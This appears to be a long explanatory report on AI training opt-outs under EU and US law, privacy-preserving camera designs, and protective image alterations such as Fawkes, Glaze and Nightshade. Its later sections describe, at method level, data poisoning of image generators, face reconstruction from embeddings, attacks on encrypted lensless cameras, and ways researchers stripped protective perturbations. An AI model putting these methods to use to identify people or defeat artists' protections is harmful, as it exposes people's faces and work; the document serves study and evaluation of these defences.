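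The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on how Article 4 applies to AI training. Its first case on generative AI is a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google over chatbot answers. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) gave the court non-binding advice on 3 November. He considers the questions about training hypothetical because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained its models on the publisher's articles. He discusses them anyway, partly in provisional terms, and thinks that training involves copying protected works. If the judges follow his advice to decide only what the case requires, the scope of the opt-out will remain unsettled after their ruling.

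A more basic problem with the doorway camera is that Article 4 concerns copyright. Footage from a fixed camera that films automatically may not legally count as a work with an author, and any rights in it would belong to the shop owner, not the visitors. The owner therefore needs no copyright exception to run face recognition on the footage.

### American law on removing marks and breaking locks

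The United States has no general equivalent of the European opt-out. Judges in two 2025 cases against Anthropic and Meta treated training on copyrighted books as fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission, though Lee and colleagues note that the alleged use of pirated sources remained in dispute. Copyright owners have therefore also turned to two sections of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998.

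*AI Copyright Litigation Update* (Contreras, 2026) begins its survey of the case law with Section 1202, which restricts the removal of copyright management information such as a work's title, author and owner. The statute also lists terms and conditions for using the work, so a lawyer could argue that a CAWG mark qualifies. But the owner must show that the defendant removed the information knowing, or having reason to know, that this would assist or hide infringement. In 2025 a federal judge in California rejected such a claim against Meta because he had already found the training to be fair use, which left no infringement to hide. New York judges had earlier split over similar claims against OpenAI, dismissing one from the news site Raw Story and allowing one from The Intercept to continue. The restriction on removal also doesn't cover a developer who leaves the mark in place and trains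 on the picture anyway.

Section 1201 prohibits bypassing technology that effectively controls access to a work. A permission mark doesn't control access, because any software can open the file. A federal judge in New York applied similar reasoning in late 2025 when he dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had violated this section by ignoring robots.txt. Encryption does control access, so a company that breaks it to reach a photograph has a harder case to argue.

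The COPIED Act, a bill that US senators introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would go much further by prohibiting people from knowingly using copyrighted content with attached provenance information to train AI without the owner's express consent. The provenance record would trigger the prohibition, so the owner would not need a separate mark. The bill would also prohibit most tampering with the record and let regulators and owners sue.

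A 2025 amendment to California's AI Transparency Act covers capture devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028. Where technically feasible, their makers must offer users an embedded disclosure of the manufacturer, device and time, and turn it on by default. From 2027, large online platforms must, among other duties, not knowingly strip provenance data that follows recognised standards. These rules do not require devices to record whether AI may use a picture. But if Congress also passed the COPIED Act, California's default could put most photographs from new phones off limits for AI training without consent, including those taken by people who had never opened the settings menu.

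### Copies without the mark

The most common technical objection to marks inside files is that copies often lose them. Many platforms and publishers remove metadata when they process an image, which Bitkom calls "metadata decay". Suppose a photographer posts one marked picture and other people post 40 copies, of which 35 have lost the mark. A developer who obeys every mark it finds can still train on those 35. Under the European rule, a work without a reservation is open to mining, so a photographer who refused can appear never to have objected because someone else's software removed the mark.

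IPTC replies that marks on a website are worse in this respect. A file mark travels with the picture unless someone strips it, while a robots.txt rule covers only the site that posted it. Picture agencies have another reason to want marks in files. IPTC's *A Proposal for Communicating Data Mining Rights from Copyright Holders* (2025) notes that much of the material on publishers' sites belongs to wire services, agencies and freelancers, so the site's owner is often the wrong person to give or refuse permission. In its policy brief *Considerations of opt out compliance policies* (2024), Open Future expected that developers would eventually need to read both file and website marks.

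Another approach is to recognise the picture without relying on its metadata. A study for the Commission supports a fingerprint-based EU registry of reservations, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint is designed to stay stable when someone converts the file or makes a near-identical copy. A developer would fingerprint each image it collected and check the registry for a match. One refusal could then cover all 40 copies in the example.

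Bitkom objects that fingerprints sometimes match the wrong picture, and that these errors add up across the whole web. But if one image in 10,000 matched wrongly, a developer with 12.8 billion images would needlessly discard 1.28 million, or 0.01 per cent, which seems a small loss. Missed matches are more serious, because the owner would not learn of them. Under the study's proposal, the registry would not decide who owns a work, so someone could register another person's picture. Registries also need somebody to keep running them. The company Spawning apparently ceased operations in summer 2025, and Keller reports that its Do Not Train registry closed with it.

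Lee and colleagues favour changing the default so that developers need explicit permission, and IPTC has asked the US government for the same approach using marks inside files. A copy without its mark would then be unavailable for training, so developers would have a reason to want platforms to preserve metadata. But people who train models for research or public benefit would lose access to the enormous number of pictures whose owners never considered the question or can no longer be found.

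## Removing information before it leaves the device

A file with a permission mark still contains the whole picture, so the developer decides whether to respect the mark. If the capture device leaves a face out of the file, the developer no longer has that choice for that face.

Suppose the doorway camera's sensor averages the light over each block of four points. If the four brightness values are 10, 20, 30 and 40, the camera records 25. It would also record 25 if all four values were 25, so nobody can tell from the recording which values the scene contained. In general, no later processing of a recording can add information about the scene that the recording does not already contain. Information theorists call this rule the data processing inequality.

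A model can still guess at the missing detail, as when an image generator trained on millions of faces sharpens a blurred face by adding the kind of eyes and skin that usually go with such a blur. The result can look convincing and show the wrong person. Guesses improve when the recording leaves few possibilities or when other information is available, such as a list of the shop's staff. The rule also applies to everything the camera recorded, taken together, so several poor frames of the same woman can contain more information than any one of them.

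### Ways to record less

The simplest way to remove information is to blur the picture or lower its resolution. Carvalho, Ennaffi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Design of Privacy-Aware Cameras*, simulated a street camera whose lens stays focused on a distant point, so that anything close enough to be legible comes out blurred. They also tried removing colour, because colour can help to pick out somebody's belongings. Nobody can switch off such a lens remotely, but it also blurs harmless detail.

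Other designers train the lens like a model, so that it discards some details and keeps others. *Privacy-preserving Optics for Enhancing Protection in Face De-identification* describes adjusting the surface of a simulated lens jointly with a program that locates facial features. The lens removed the fine detail that identifies people but kept the angle of the head and the position of the eyes, nose and mouth. A generator then drew a new face in the same pose, in the style of another person's photograph. The researchers also built a prototype camera. According to the paper, each earlier learned lens served only the task it was trained for.

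Bai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *To image, or not to image*, made 3D-printed optical layers that form an image of a handwritten 2 but turn every other digit into a noise-like pattern. They demonstrated this with terahertz waves, which are much longer than the waves of visible light. They measured the erasure by how little the output resembled the original digit, but low resemblance is weak evidence that the information is gone. A picture with its points shuffled also looks little like the original, and somebody who knows the order can restore it. The same team designed a version that shuffles the 2s in this way. The doorway is also a harder case than separate digits, because the optics should erase a person's face but keep enough of the body for the software to count.

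A lensless camera has a patterned sheet, called a mask, where the lens would be. The mask spreads the light from each point of the scene over much of the sensor, so the raw recording looks meaningless to a person. Software can use the mask's pattern to reconstruct a picture from the recording. A single-pixel camera has one light detector. It lights the scene with a series of patterns and records one number for each, so its designer can limit the detail by using fewer patterns.

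Finally, a sensor can output only an answer, such as "three people". The position paper *Machine Learning Sensors* (Warden, Stewart and colleagues, 2022) describes a person detector with three metal pins. Two supply power, and the third carries a signal while somebody is present. Inside, a small camera feeds a processor that runs a detection model. The camera forms an ordinary picture, but the sensor has no connection through which the picture could leave.

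### How much a recording can contain

Lian and colleagues, whose conditional imaging paper appeared in October 2026, use a formula for the most information that a camera can record. It treats the camera as a set of separate channels, each of which carries one pattern of light and dark from the scene to the sensor. One channel might carry the overall brightness, another the difference between the left and right halves, and others finer detail. The optics pass some channels strongly and others weakly, and the sensor adds noise to all of them. The information in the recording, measured in bits, is at most the sum over all channels of

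½ × log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio)

The signal-to-noise ratio is the power of the channel's signal at the sensor divided by the power of the noise.

Suppose a very crude doorway camera has one channel, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15. Its recording contains at most ½ × log₂(16) = 2 bits about the scene, enough to distinguish four cases. Picking one person out of 1,000 equally likely people takes log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. Two bits would typically narrow the 1,000 people down to about 250, so no software can reliably name a visitor from this recording alone. Unlike a contract, this limit is guaranteed to hold for future models as well as present ones.

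However, the limit is an average over all visitors. On its own, a limit of 2 bits would allow a recording that identifies 177 of the 1,000 people with certainty and shows only that anyone else is not one of the 177. The limit also applies only to what the recording adds to what the observer already knows. If the observer knows that the visitor is one of four employees, 2 bits are enough to identify her.

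The calculation also covers a single frame. If the woman stands still for 16 frames, an observer can average them, which raises the signal-to-noise ratio to 240 and the limit to almost 4 bits. Adding channels raises the limit more than adding frames. Five channels like this one allow 10 bits in a single frame, so the formula no longer rules out identification.

A camera with a high limit does not necessarily reveal identity. A sensor with 12 readings has at most 12 channels, and at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 they could carry up to 24 bits. That is enough in principle to distinguish more than 16 million people, but many of those bits may describe the lighting, the floor or the woman's coat. Almost any useful camera has a limit far above 10 bits, so its designer has to attack it and report how much the attacks recover.

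### Why fixed optics do not keep a secret

Lian and colleagues' argument against using fixed optics for footage that only the police could restore depends on what the optics do to these channels. Optics that weaken the channels carrying facial detail until noise swamps them hide the detail from everyone, including the police. If the optics only mix the channels, anyone who knows how they mix the light can undo the mixing.

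The second half of this argument depends on more than information theory. A manufacturer could keep a mask's exact pattern secret, so that the mask works like a key. But the same key covers every frame the camera takes, so an attacker who learns it can read them all.

Bezzam, Vetterli and Simeoni (2022), in *Privacy-Enhancing Optical Embeddings for Lensless Classification*, simulated two such attacks on pictures of faces. They scored how close each restored picture was to the original in decibels (dB), where a score 10 dB higher means a tenth of the average squared error. The faces became recognisable at about 16 dB.

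In the first attack, the attacker had obtained the mask's pattern. With a sensor of 384 by 512 points, the restored pictures scored 22.6 dB. With the wrong pattern, they scored 11.9 dB and looked like noise. Reducing the sensor to 24 by 32 points stopped this attack, lowering the score with the right pattern to 11.7 dB.

In the second attack, the attacker did not know the pattern but trained a model on original pictures paired with the camera's recordings of them. With 100,000 pairs, the model scored 19.3 dB on the 24-by-32 sensor, so the coarse resolution that had stopped the first attack did not stop this one. Switching between 100 masks improved protection, lowering the model's score to 16.1 dB, close to the point at which faces became recognisable.

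A later test on real hardware gave a similar result. In *Encryption and Authentication with a Lensless Camera Based on a Programmable Mask*, Bezzam and Vetterli (2025) showed 25,000 general photographs on a screen in front of a camera that cost about $100 to build. A model trained on leaked pairs scored 17.9 dB when the mask stayed the same and 13.7 dB when it varied. A legitimate user who knew the varying masks scored 18.5 dB. An attacker without the key could therefore restore pictures from the fixed-mask camera almost as well as a legitimate user could from the varying-mask camera.

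Bezzam and Vetterli also calculate that guessing the mask by trial and error would be harder than breaking AES-256, a standard digital cipher. That comparison covers only attackers who guess the mask, which the trained model never had to do. A mask that is only about 60 per cent correct also gives a discernible picture, whereas one wrong bit in an AES key gives nonsense.

*OPENCAM* (Khan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) states the limitation more generally. Because optical parts combine light linearly, an attacker with enough matching scenes and recordings can always estimate what those parts do. The team claims protection for its own two-mask camera only against attackers who can watch the video stream but cannot get near the device. That might be enough against a hacker abroad, but the shop owner can put anything in front of the doorway camera and see what it records.

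### Changing the optics for every frame

Lian and colleagues use a new key for each frame. In their prototype, the key is a set of 36 random numbers that control how an electronic layer at the camera's opening bends the light. The camera encrypts these numbers and sends them separately from the recording. Anyone with the numbers for a frame can calculate how the light spread and restore the picture. The host of a holiday flat, for example, could recover footage of the evening when guests damaged it, while the rest of their stay remained unreadable.

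The blur must spread the light from each point widely enough to cover a facial feature, or a viewer could recognise the face in the raw recording. If it spreads the light too widely, even the authorised person cannot restore the picture.

To test the prototype, the team projected photographs from a public collection of faces and recorded them through the changing optics. It used 10,304 recordings to train attacking models and another 2,578 for testing. Deblurring programs that had to estimate both the picture and the blur scored 11 to 15 dB. The trained models scored 19 to 21 dB, and restoration with the correct numbers scored 27.8 dB.

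Decibels do not measure whether a person is recognisable, so the team also ran face recognition software. Without the key, a face detector found a face in almost none of the recordings. The trained models restored some pictures well enough for the detector to find a face. The team used only these pictures in the next step, a choice that favoured the attacker. The recognition software then judged whether two pictures showed the same person.

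The team reports the result as an AUC, the probability that the software scores a random pair showing the same person higher than a random pair showing different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The software scored 1.00 on the original photographs, 0.91 on pictures restored with the key, and 0.67 on the best restorations without the key.

A score of 0.67 means that some identity information got through, though not enough to pick a stranger out of a large crowd from one picture. The verification test was small, with 20 people and five pictures of each. The recognition software was not trained on restored pictures, which an attacker could do. The attacks also used only one frame at a time. A woman walking through a doorway appears in dozens of frames, all blurred differently, and an attacker could search for the one face that fits them all. A test on video of real people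 would show whether the gap remains.

Conditional imaging hides information reversibly. It resembles encrypting a finished recording, except that the sensor never forms a readable picture. Anyone with both the recording and its 36 numbers can recover a fairly good photograph, so the privacy of the shop's visitors depends on whoever keeps the numbers.

### Faces rebuilt from stored measurements

A device can also delete the picture and keep a list of measurements of it, called an embedding, as the mall directories in Canada did. Two pictures of the same face give similar embeddings, so anyone with a stored embedding and the software that produced it can search for the person. A company might still argue that the embedding is harmless because nobody can see a face in it.

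Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, tested whether an image generator could reconstruct a face from its embedding. They assumed that the attacker had a leaked embedding and could run pictures through the software that made it, but could not see how the software worked. They tested the generator on pictures of 1,000 people who were not in its training data, and it drew five faces for each embedding. They then checked whether four other face recognition systems accepted the drawings as the original person, with each system set to accept a stranger 1 per cent of the time.

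For two ordinary face recognition models, the checking systems accepted an average of 84 and 77 per cent of the drawings. For four models designed to protect privacy, the averages ranged from 68 to 84 per cent. Most such models hide the picture on its way into the software but leave the embedding unprotected. The results varied a lot between the checking systems. With one of the ordinary models, the most lenient system accepted 99 per cent and the strictest 66 per cent.

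Low-resolution photographs gave only limited protection. When the embeddings came from 500 photographs of 112 by 112 pixels, the average was still 63 per cent. The doorway camera could easily capture a face at that resolution.

Methods that scramble the embedding itself did better, though not consistently. For two of the three methods tested, three of the four checking systems accepted at most about 15 per cent of the drawings, but the fourth accepted 50 per cent for one method and 79 per cent for the other. The third method failed more broadly, with acceptance between 55 and 82 per cent. It may protect people better when each user has a different random setting, as its designers intended, because the researchers used the same setting for everyone in that test.

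The generator has to fill in whatever the embedding leaves out, which probably includes the background and the lighting. But the embedding is designed to record what distinguishes one face from another, and the drawings show that it keeps much of this information. This test suggests that, although the Canadian directories deleted photographs quickly, somebody who obtained the database and the software could still have produced recognisable faces.

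Software that swaps each face for an invented one can also leave faint traces of the original. *HYDRO* (Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers have trained models to reverse several methods of this kind by using these traces. Its own method adds random noise to the altered face to destroy them, then cleans up the result. The paper reports that this cuts the success of reconstruction attacks by 85.7 per cent on average, so an attack that used to work on 70 faces in 100 would work on about 10. Like averaging four points, adding noise discards information that no later step can bring back.

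### Confining a camera to one task

Some designers make the stronger claim that their camera can perform only one task. In *Key-Nets*, Byrne, DeCann and Bloom (2020) say their sensor "cannot be repurposed to another ML task". The sensor's optics shuffle the points of the picture and change their brightness, and the team adjusts a neural network to work directly on the altered picture.

Suppose a sensor has two points that read 5 and 8, and a network multiplies the first reading by 2 and the second by 3, then adds the results to get 34. If the optics swap the points, the sensor records 8 and 5. A network with its multipliers also swapped calculates 3 × 8 + 2 × 5, which is still 34, without putting the picture back in order. A network with the original multipliers gets 31, which is wrong.

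Shuffling removes no information, and the design requires that the key can restore the original picture exactly. Whoever holds the key to the doorway sensor could therefore adapt a face recognition network to it as easily as a counting network. The design also assumes that the sensor stays secret and physically protected, for instance in a locked room. But the shop owner's sensor hangs over a public entrance, and it belongs to the person whose use of it visitors might want to limit. Byrne and colleagues tested the optics only in simulation. Three years later, Khan and colleagues observed that nobody had yet shown that the proposed bundles of optical fibre could shuffle points in this way.

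Carvalho and colleagues' street camera removes information by blurring its pictures. They tested whether it could hide licence plates and still be useful. In 121 street pictures, software read about 40 per cent of the plates when the pictures were sharp and about 4 per cent when blurred. Blurring reduced accuracy much less for software that labels each part of a picture as road, car, person and so on.

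But they never retrained the plate reader on blurred pictures. In a separate experiment with stronger blur, they did retrain the labelling software. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.65 on sharp pictures and 0.49 on blurred ones, which rose to 0.61 after it was trained on blurred pictures. A retrained plate reader might not recover as well, since it needs finer detail, but the 4 per cent figure does not show how much information the blurred pictures still contain. Somebody who wanted to identify people from a blurred doorway camera would train a recogniser on blurred faces.

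The protection from an answer-only sensor depends much less on the strength of the attacker's model. If the doorway sensor reports an hourly total between 0 and 255, it releases 8 bits an hour, or 192 bits a day, and nothing else is available to train an image generator or match a face. The limit applies to the platform, the police and any later buyer of the data, and it does not expire. If the sensor works as its maker describes, it meets the earlier standard of reliable restriction for image generation and face matching.

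The accuracy of the maker's description matters because faulty or dishonest software could use the same 8 bits to report "customer number 41" instead of "41 customers". Warden and colleagues therefore want makers to publish a datasheet for each sensor and let outsiders inspect it. They also want sensors to have no network connection and no software updates, so that an auditor's findings stay true after the sale.

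The paper suggests allowing new model settings, preferably loaded at the factory, for cases such as a farm that might want to detect rodents instead of people. If a buyer could load new settings, a pin that used to signal that someone is present could instead signal that a particular person is present.

Each of these sensors needs its own processor, which adds to the price and, at least at first, to the power consumption. Nobody can update the detection model, so any fault in it is permanent. Warden and colleagues warn that a detector trained on pictures taken horizontally may miss people seen from above. The doorway camera sits above the door, so its owner would have to check the count before relying on it.

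### Counting people without identifying them

A shop owner who wants more than a total might consider a coarse picture instead. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Pixel Vision-Language Model for Intrinsic Privacy-Preserving Behavioral Intelligence*, measured how well such pictures protect privacy and how useful they remain. The team, from China Telecom, wants to detect bullying and harassment in toilets and changing rooms, where ordinary cameras would be unacceptable. They simulated a single-pixel camera that used between 1,000 and 4,000 light patterns and ran a commercial face recognition system on its pictures. The system correctly named every person in the original pictures.

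The tests of counting and abnormal-behaviour detection used a separate set of AI-generated scenes because real footage of such places is hard to obtain. The counting error in the table is the average difference between the software's count and the true number of people in a picture.

| Light patterns | Faces named correctly | Average counting error | Abnormal behaviour judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
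| 1,000 | 0% | 1.64 people | 41% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 0.98 people | 58% |
| 3,000 | 3.8% | 0.85 people | 72% |
| 4,000 | 13.5% | 0.69 people | 77% |

An and colleagues recommend between 2,000 and 3,000 patterns, a range in which they consider identification close to chance. At 3,000, however, it was well above chance. In the largest test, the system had to choose among 400 people and was right 3.75 per cent of the time, compared with 0.25 per cent for random guessing, even though it had no special training on such pictures. Using close to 2,000 patterns looks safer, but the count of people was then wrong by almost one per picture. That would be a serious error at a shop door, where usually only one or two people are in view.

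Counting can therefore still work when face recognition mostly fails, though this experiment does not show that the counts are accurate. Lian and colleagues also say that software can count people in their blurred recordings without restoring any faces. Counting a shop's visitors is harder than counting the people in each frame. If the woman steps outside for a call and comes back, the software has to recognise her, at least for a few minutes, to avoid counting her twice. An answer-only sensor could do this internally and then delete its record of her, while a coarse camera that sends its pictures elsewhere has to include enough detail for somebody else's software to recognise her.

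All these identification tests concern faces, but people can be recognised in other ways. An and colleagues' system is meant to show what people are doing, so it has to keep the shape and movement of the body, and people differ in build and in the way they walk. Blur removes fine detail first, so the colour of a coat and the height of its wearer may still be visible when the face is not. Clothes change from day to day, but within one afternoon a red coat could link the woman in the doorway to footage from a sharper camera across the street.

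Weak clues can add up to an identification. Suppose the shop has about 1,000 regular customers and a blurred recording reveals the woman's height group out of four (2 bits), her sex (1 bit), her coat colour out of eight (3 bits) and her usual time of visit out of 16 periods of the day (4 bits). If these clues were independent and evenly spread, they would provide the 10 bits needed to single her out. Real clues overlap (taller customers are more often men, for example), so they would usually leave a small group of candidates instead of one person.

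Clues of this kind can survive in very little data. Bezzam and colleagues trained a classifier to tell men from women using only 12 numbers from a simulated lensless camera. The classifier was right 81 per cent of the time with a mask designed for the purpose, and about 70 per cent with a random mask. Always answering "woman" would have been right 58 per cent of the time.

Even a perfect count can identify someone to a person who knows the shop. If the same employee always opens alone, her manager can tell without a picture that a count of one at 6:50 means she arrived then. Reporting only hourly totals would hide the minute she arrived but still show the owner how busy the shop was.

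## Altering images so that AI models misread them

A sensor that records less detail limits what the shop owner can see as well as what the face recogniser can use. Protective perturbations aim to mislead the recogniser while leaving the picture usable for people. *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of these methods by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), traces them to the discovery, more than a decade ago, that a change too faint for people to see can make an image classifier give a confident wrong answer. Security researchers studied this as a weakness that attackers might exploit, and protective tools let people who post photographs use it themselves.

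### How a faint change misleads a model

Suppose a face recogniser multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 points by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If someone moves every point up or down by 2 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 2. If they instead raise the points with positive weights by 2 and lower the others by 2, every change moves the score in the same direction, and it shifts by 200. A viewer could hardly tell the two altered pictures apart, but the second might turn a match into a mismatch.

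Real recognisers are more complicated, but they also rely on many faint signals that people ignore. Someone posting a photograph does not know the weights of the models that will process it, but an alteration calculated to mislead one model often misleads others trained separately. Designers therefore calculate the alteration using a stand-in model and hope that it also misleads the models that process the photograph.

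An altered image still contains the information about the face. *CamPro* demonstrates this with 1,000 pictures of people turned into colour negatives. A standard recogniser matched only 1.6 per cent of the faces to the originals, although anyone can turn a negative back into the original picture. A friend can also still recognise the person in a faintly altered portrait. The protection therefore works only if the recipient's software cannot use information that a person can.

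People alter images with one of two aims. The first is to stop software from matching the altered image itself, as when the doorway camera alters its own frames. The second is to spoil a model built from the altered images. For example, the woman in the doorway might alter the portraits she posts online so that a face recogniser built from them could not identify her in the shop's unaltered footage. That alteration may have to work for years, because somebody could collect her portraits now and build the recogniser much later.

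### CamPro's altered camera

*CamPro* pursues the first aim inside the camera. It adjusts only nine numbers for colour correction and 32 points on the brightness curve. The designers tuned these settings against a face recogniser that they kept retraining on the altered pictures, while training a person detector to still find people in them. The camera applies the final settings to every picture, so it needs no extra computing power.

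In a simulation, ten face recognition models had to identify people from a set of 10,126. Their average accuracy was 84.3 per cent on ordinary pictures and 0.3 per cent on altered ones, although the designers had used only one of the ten to tune the alterations. In a second test, the team pointed a real camera module at faces on a monitor, with 1,680 people to choose from. Altering the images reduced accuracy from 95.9 to 0.13 per cent.

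Retraining the opposing recogniser made a large difference. Without it, the recogniser the designers had tuned against still scored only 1.5 per cent, but the other nine averaged 16.4 per cent and the best reached 40.4 per cent. An alteration that works very well against the model it was tuned on can therefore work much less well against others.

Altering the pictures moderately reduced the person detector's score, from 0.578 to 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector scored 0.284 with a low-resolution camera and 0.395 with a defocused one, each set to give similar protection.

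CamPro's pictures look much worse to human viewers, because the colours are plainly wrong. The altered pictures scored only 10.8 dB for closeness to the originals. A separate program can raise this to 21.5 dB, but the designers trained it to obscure the faces. They had considered limiting the alteration so that pictures would look normal, but found that slight changes gave poor protection. CamPro also removes some information, because its settings turn many different original colours into the same one.

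The designers then assumed an attacker who knew all the settings, and retrained 40 recognisers on altered faces. The best one named 19.5 per cent of people correctly. The most successful training method averaged 11.2 per cent across the ten types of recogniser. That average is too low to name a stranger reliably from one picture, but it is about 37 times the original 0.3 per cent and more than 1,000 times better than guessing among 10,126 people.

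The retrained recognisers kept improving on their training pictures but improved little on new ones, which the designers attribute to missing facial detail. If they are right, much of the protection that remained after retraining came from removing information rather than misleading the model. The ten types of recogniser date from 2015 to 2022, so the test does not show how one designed today would perform.

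### Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade

The best-known protective tools are programs that people run on their own pictures before posting them. One is Fawkes, an academic tool released in July 2020. Users alter every portrait they post, so that a facial recogniser built from those portraits learns misleading features and fails on an ordinary photograph taken by a stalker or a security camera. According to *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021), Fawkes promised "strong protection" and had 500,000 downloads by April 2021.

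Glaze, a free tool released in March 2023, is for artists who fear that someone will adapt an image generator to imitate their style. *Glaze* (2023) reports that the protection withstood image smoothing and, in initial tests, a method that copies a style from a single picture. The picture in those tests was *Musa Victoriosa* by Karla Ortiz, the first artwork released publicly with Glaze protection. The paper also describes two limitations. People can still imitate an artist from older, untreated works, and making such a tool future-proof is an inherent challenge.

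The same team's Nightshade is designed to damage the image generator itself. To a person, a treated picture still matches its caption, but a model processes it as something quite different. A generator trained on enough of these pictures learns the wrong meaning for a word in the caption. *Nightshade* (2023) claims that a small number is enough, and suggests that Disney might treat its images of Cinderella. It presents the tool as an incentive for developers to respect opt-outs. This would add a penalty for ignoring permission marks, which mostly carry none.

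### How the protections held up

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, they altered every picture of one celebrity that the recogniser's builder would collect, then tested whether the recogniser could identify that person in unaltered pictures. An existing recogniser failed on 55 to 77 per cent of these pictures, compared with 8 per cent for unprotected people. The team then retrained it on altered pictures of other people, which anyone could make because the tools were public, and it made no more errors on protected people than on the average user.

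Switching to a newer recogniser was often enough to defeat the alterations. The first version of Fawkes worked only against the model it was designed to defeat. An update in April 2021 caused a 100 per cent error rate in its new target but failed against MagFace, a recogniser published a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a recogniser that the researchers adapted from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey.

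These tests used tidy collections and only one protected person at a time, which may have made recognition easier. But each person had altered every picture, which few people could do in practice. A single unaltered portrait among the altered ones greatly weakened the protection.

Tools meant to protect artists' work from AI imitation have also done badly. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge imitations made from protected artworks, and concluded that low-effort methods already in general use could bypass every protection tested. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on both this study and the one on Fawkes, so the two are not fully independent.

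Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *LightShed*. They trained a model on examples made with the public protection tools to recognise the patterns those tools leave in images. It detected 99.98 per cent of images treated with Nightshade, with no false alarms on untreated ones. It could also remove the alterations, and a single model worked across several tools.

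By 2026, removing protections no longer required a specialised model. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary image-editing models in eight case studies covering six protection schemes, some of them watermarks. One scheme is meant to stop people from manipulating a face with an image generator. It blocked every attempt before the pictures were cleaned, but afterwards 78 per cent of the reconstructed faces matched the original person. The oldest editing model reached 63 per cent, no better than a conventional filter, so the improvement over the filter came from the newer models.

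In another case study, the researchers adapted a generator to 19 protected pictures by Van Gogh. When they used the pictures uncleaned, a classifier put his style among its top three guesses for 1.3 per cent of the generated pictures. When they cleaned the pictures first, the figure rose to 74.6 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent for an earlier cleaning method built specifically for this protection. The researchers also tried to redesign two protection schemes to resist their cleaning, but both attempts failed.

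Protection can also disappear without anyone trying to remove it. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six protections on 2,100 editing tasks and found that alterations designed against one editing model worked poorly against models with a different architecture. When such a model redraws a protected picture, it can erase the alteration, leaving the picture open to any further editing. Someone using different software could do this by accident. *PREEMPT* (2026), which studied ordinary editing instead of deliberate removal, found that most of the loss of protection came with the first substantial edit.

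The newest results on faces are more mixed. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, point out that most researchers test a protection by shrinking the whole photograph to fit the recogniser, whereas working systems first find the face, straighten it and crop the picture. When the team processed the same protected files this way, the share of photographs that escaped recognition fell from 54.8 to 24.3 per cent for a standard method, but only from 92.9 to 86.0 per cent for the team's own method. On three newer recognisers, the standard method lost at least 90 per cent of its protection and the team's method lost 20 to 69 per cent.

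Much of this loss came from designing the alteration for the wrong kind of input. Designing alterations with the straightening step in mind raised the share of photographs protected by 24 to 58 percentage points, both on the newer recognisers and on a commercial system. An alteration designed this way can therefore work against current recognisers that its designer never saw. The study does not test how long this protection would last.

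### Why time favours the recipient

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue from three premises that such protection cannot last, however well it works when someone posts the picture.

1. Once someone has collected a copy of a picture, its owner cannot change the alteration in that copy.
2. The collector can keep the copy and decide later how to process it.
3. The collector gains new models and cleaning methods over time, and can keep using the old ones.

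Protection against the best available method can therefore only stay the same or fall. Suppose the best recogniser this year correctly identifies 10 of 100 altered faces. If next year's model identifies only 5, the collector can keep using the old one. If a model the year after identifies 60, the collector can identify at least 60 from then on.

The first premise is true of any copy outside the owner's control. The second matters most for information that stays useful, such as faces. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite evidence that a recogniser trained on pictures of someone aged 20 can still recognise them at 30. If a shop deletes its doorway footage after a month and nobody has copied it, an alteration only needs to work for that month.

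The third premise is that the collector can tell which method works best. When the protection tool is public, the collector can do this easily by running it on known faces and comparing the results. How quickly new models will defeat an old alteration is a separate, empirical question. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered ordinary photographs to mislead four leading image classifiers from around 2015, and the alterations had almost no effect on much later ones. The failures of Fawkes and LowKey against models of about the same age as the tools suggest that alterations can stop working much sooner.

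Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that every model trained by the usual method has blind spots, and that neither larger models nor new architectures have removed them, so protection can extend to each new generation of models. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept much of this, since the CLIP-based recogniser that defeated LowKey could itself be fooled by new alterations. But alterations designed against a 2027 model can protect only pictures that nobody has collected yet, and a picture collected in 2026 would mislead that model only by luck.

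Updates to the tools have the same limitation. According to *GLEAN* (2024), the Glaze team responded to published attacks by releasing version 2.1, which it said was more resistant. An update helps an artist whose style is changing, or a photographer whose next picture is valuable for what it shows, but it does much less to protect a face. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues protected half of a person's portraits with the original Fawkes and half with the update, the recogniser that the update was designed to defeat erred only 6 per cent of the time.

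Nightshade's creators rely more on the work of finding treated pictures than on the treatment lasting. They point out that an AI developer would have to check millions or billions of pictures, and that if it found the treated ones and left them out, the owners would have got what they wanted. If a developer collected a billion pictures, a million of them treated, it would miss about 200 at LightShed's detection rate. Those 200 might still do some damage if they all had the same word in their captions, since Nightshade needs few pictures, but probably not if they were spread over thousands of words. The developer could also clean the treated pictures and train on them anyway.

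Some evidence suggests that resisting a protection can make a model perform worse. *To See is Not to Learn* (2026) describes a protection for pictures with accompanying text. Training a model to withstand the alterations closed the gap on one test, but left it nearly 18 points worse than a model trained on the protected data without any countermeasure. The paper also reports that dedicated cleaning worked much better than ordinary image processing. A developer with plenty of other data might well decide that a protected collection is not worth the trouble.

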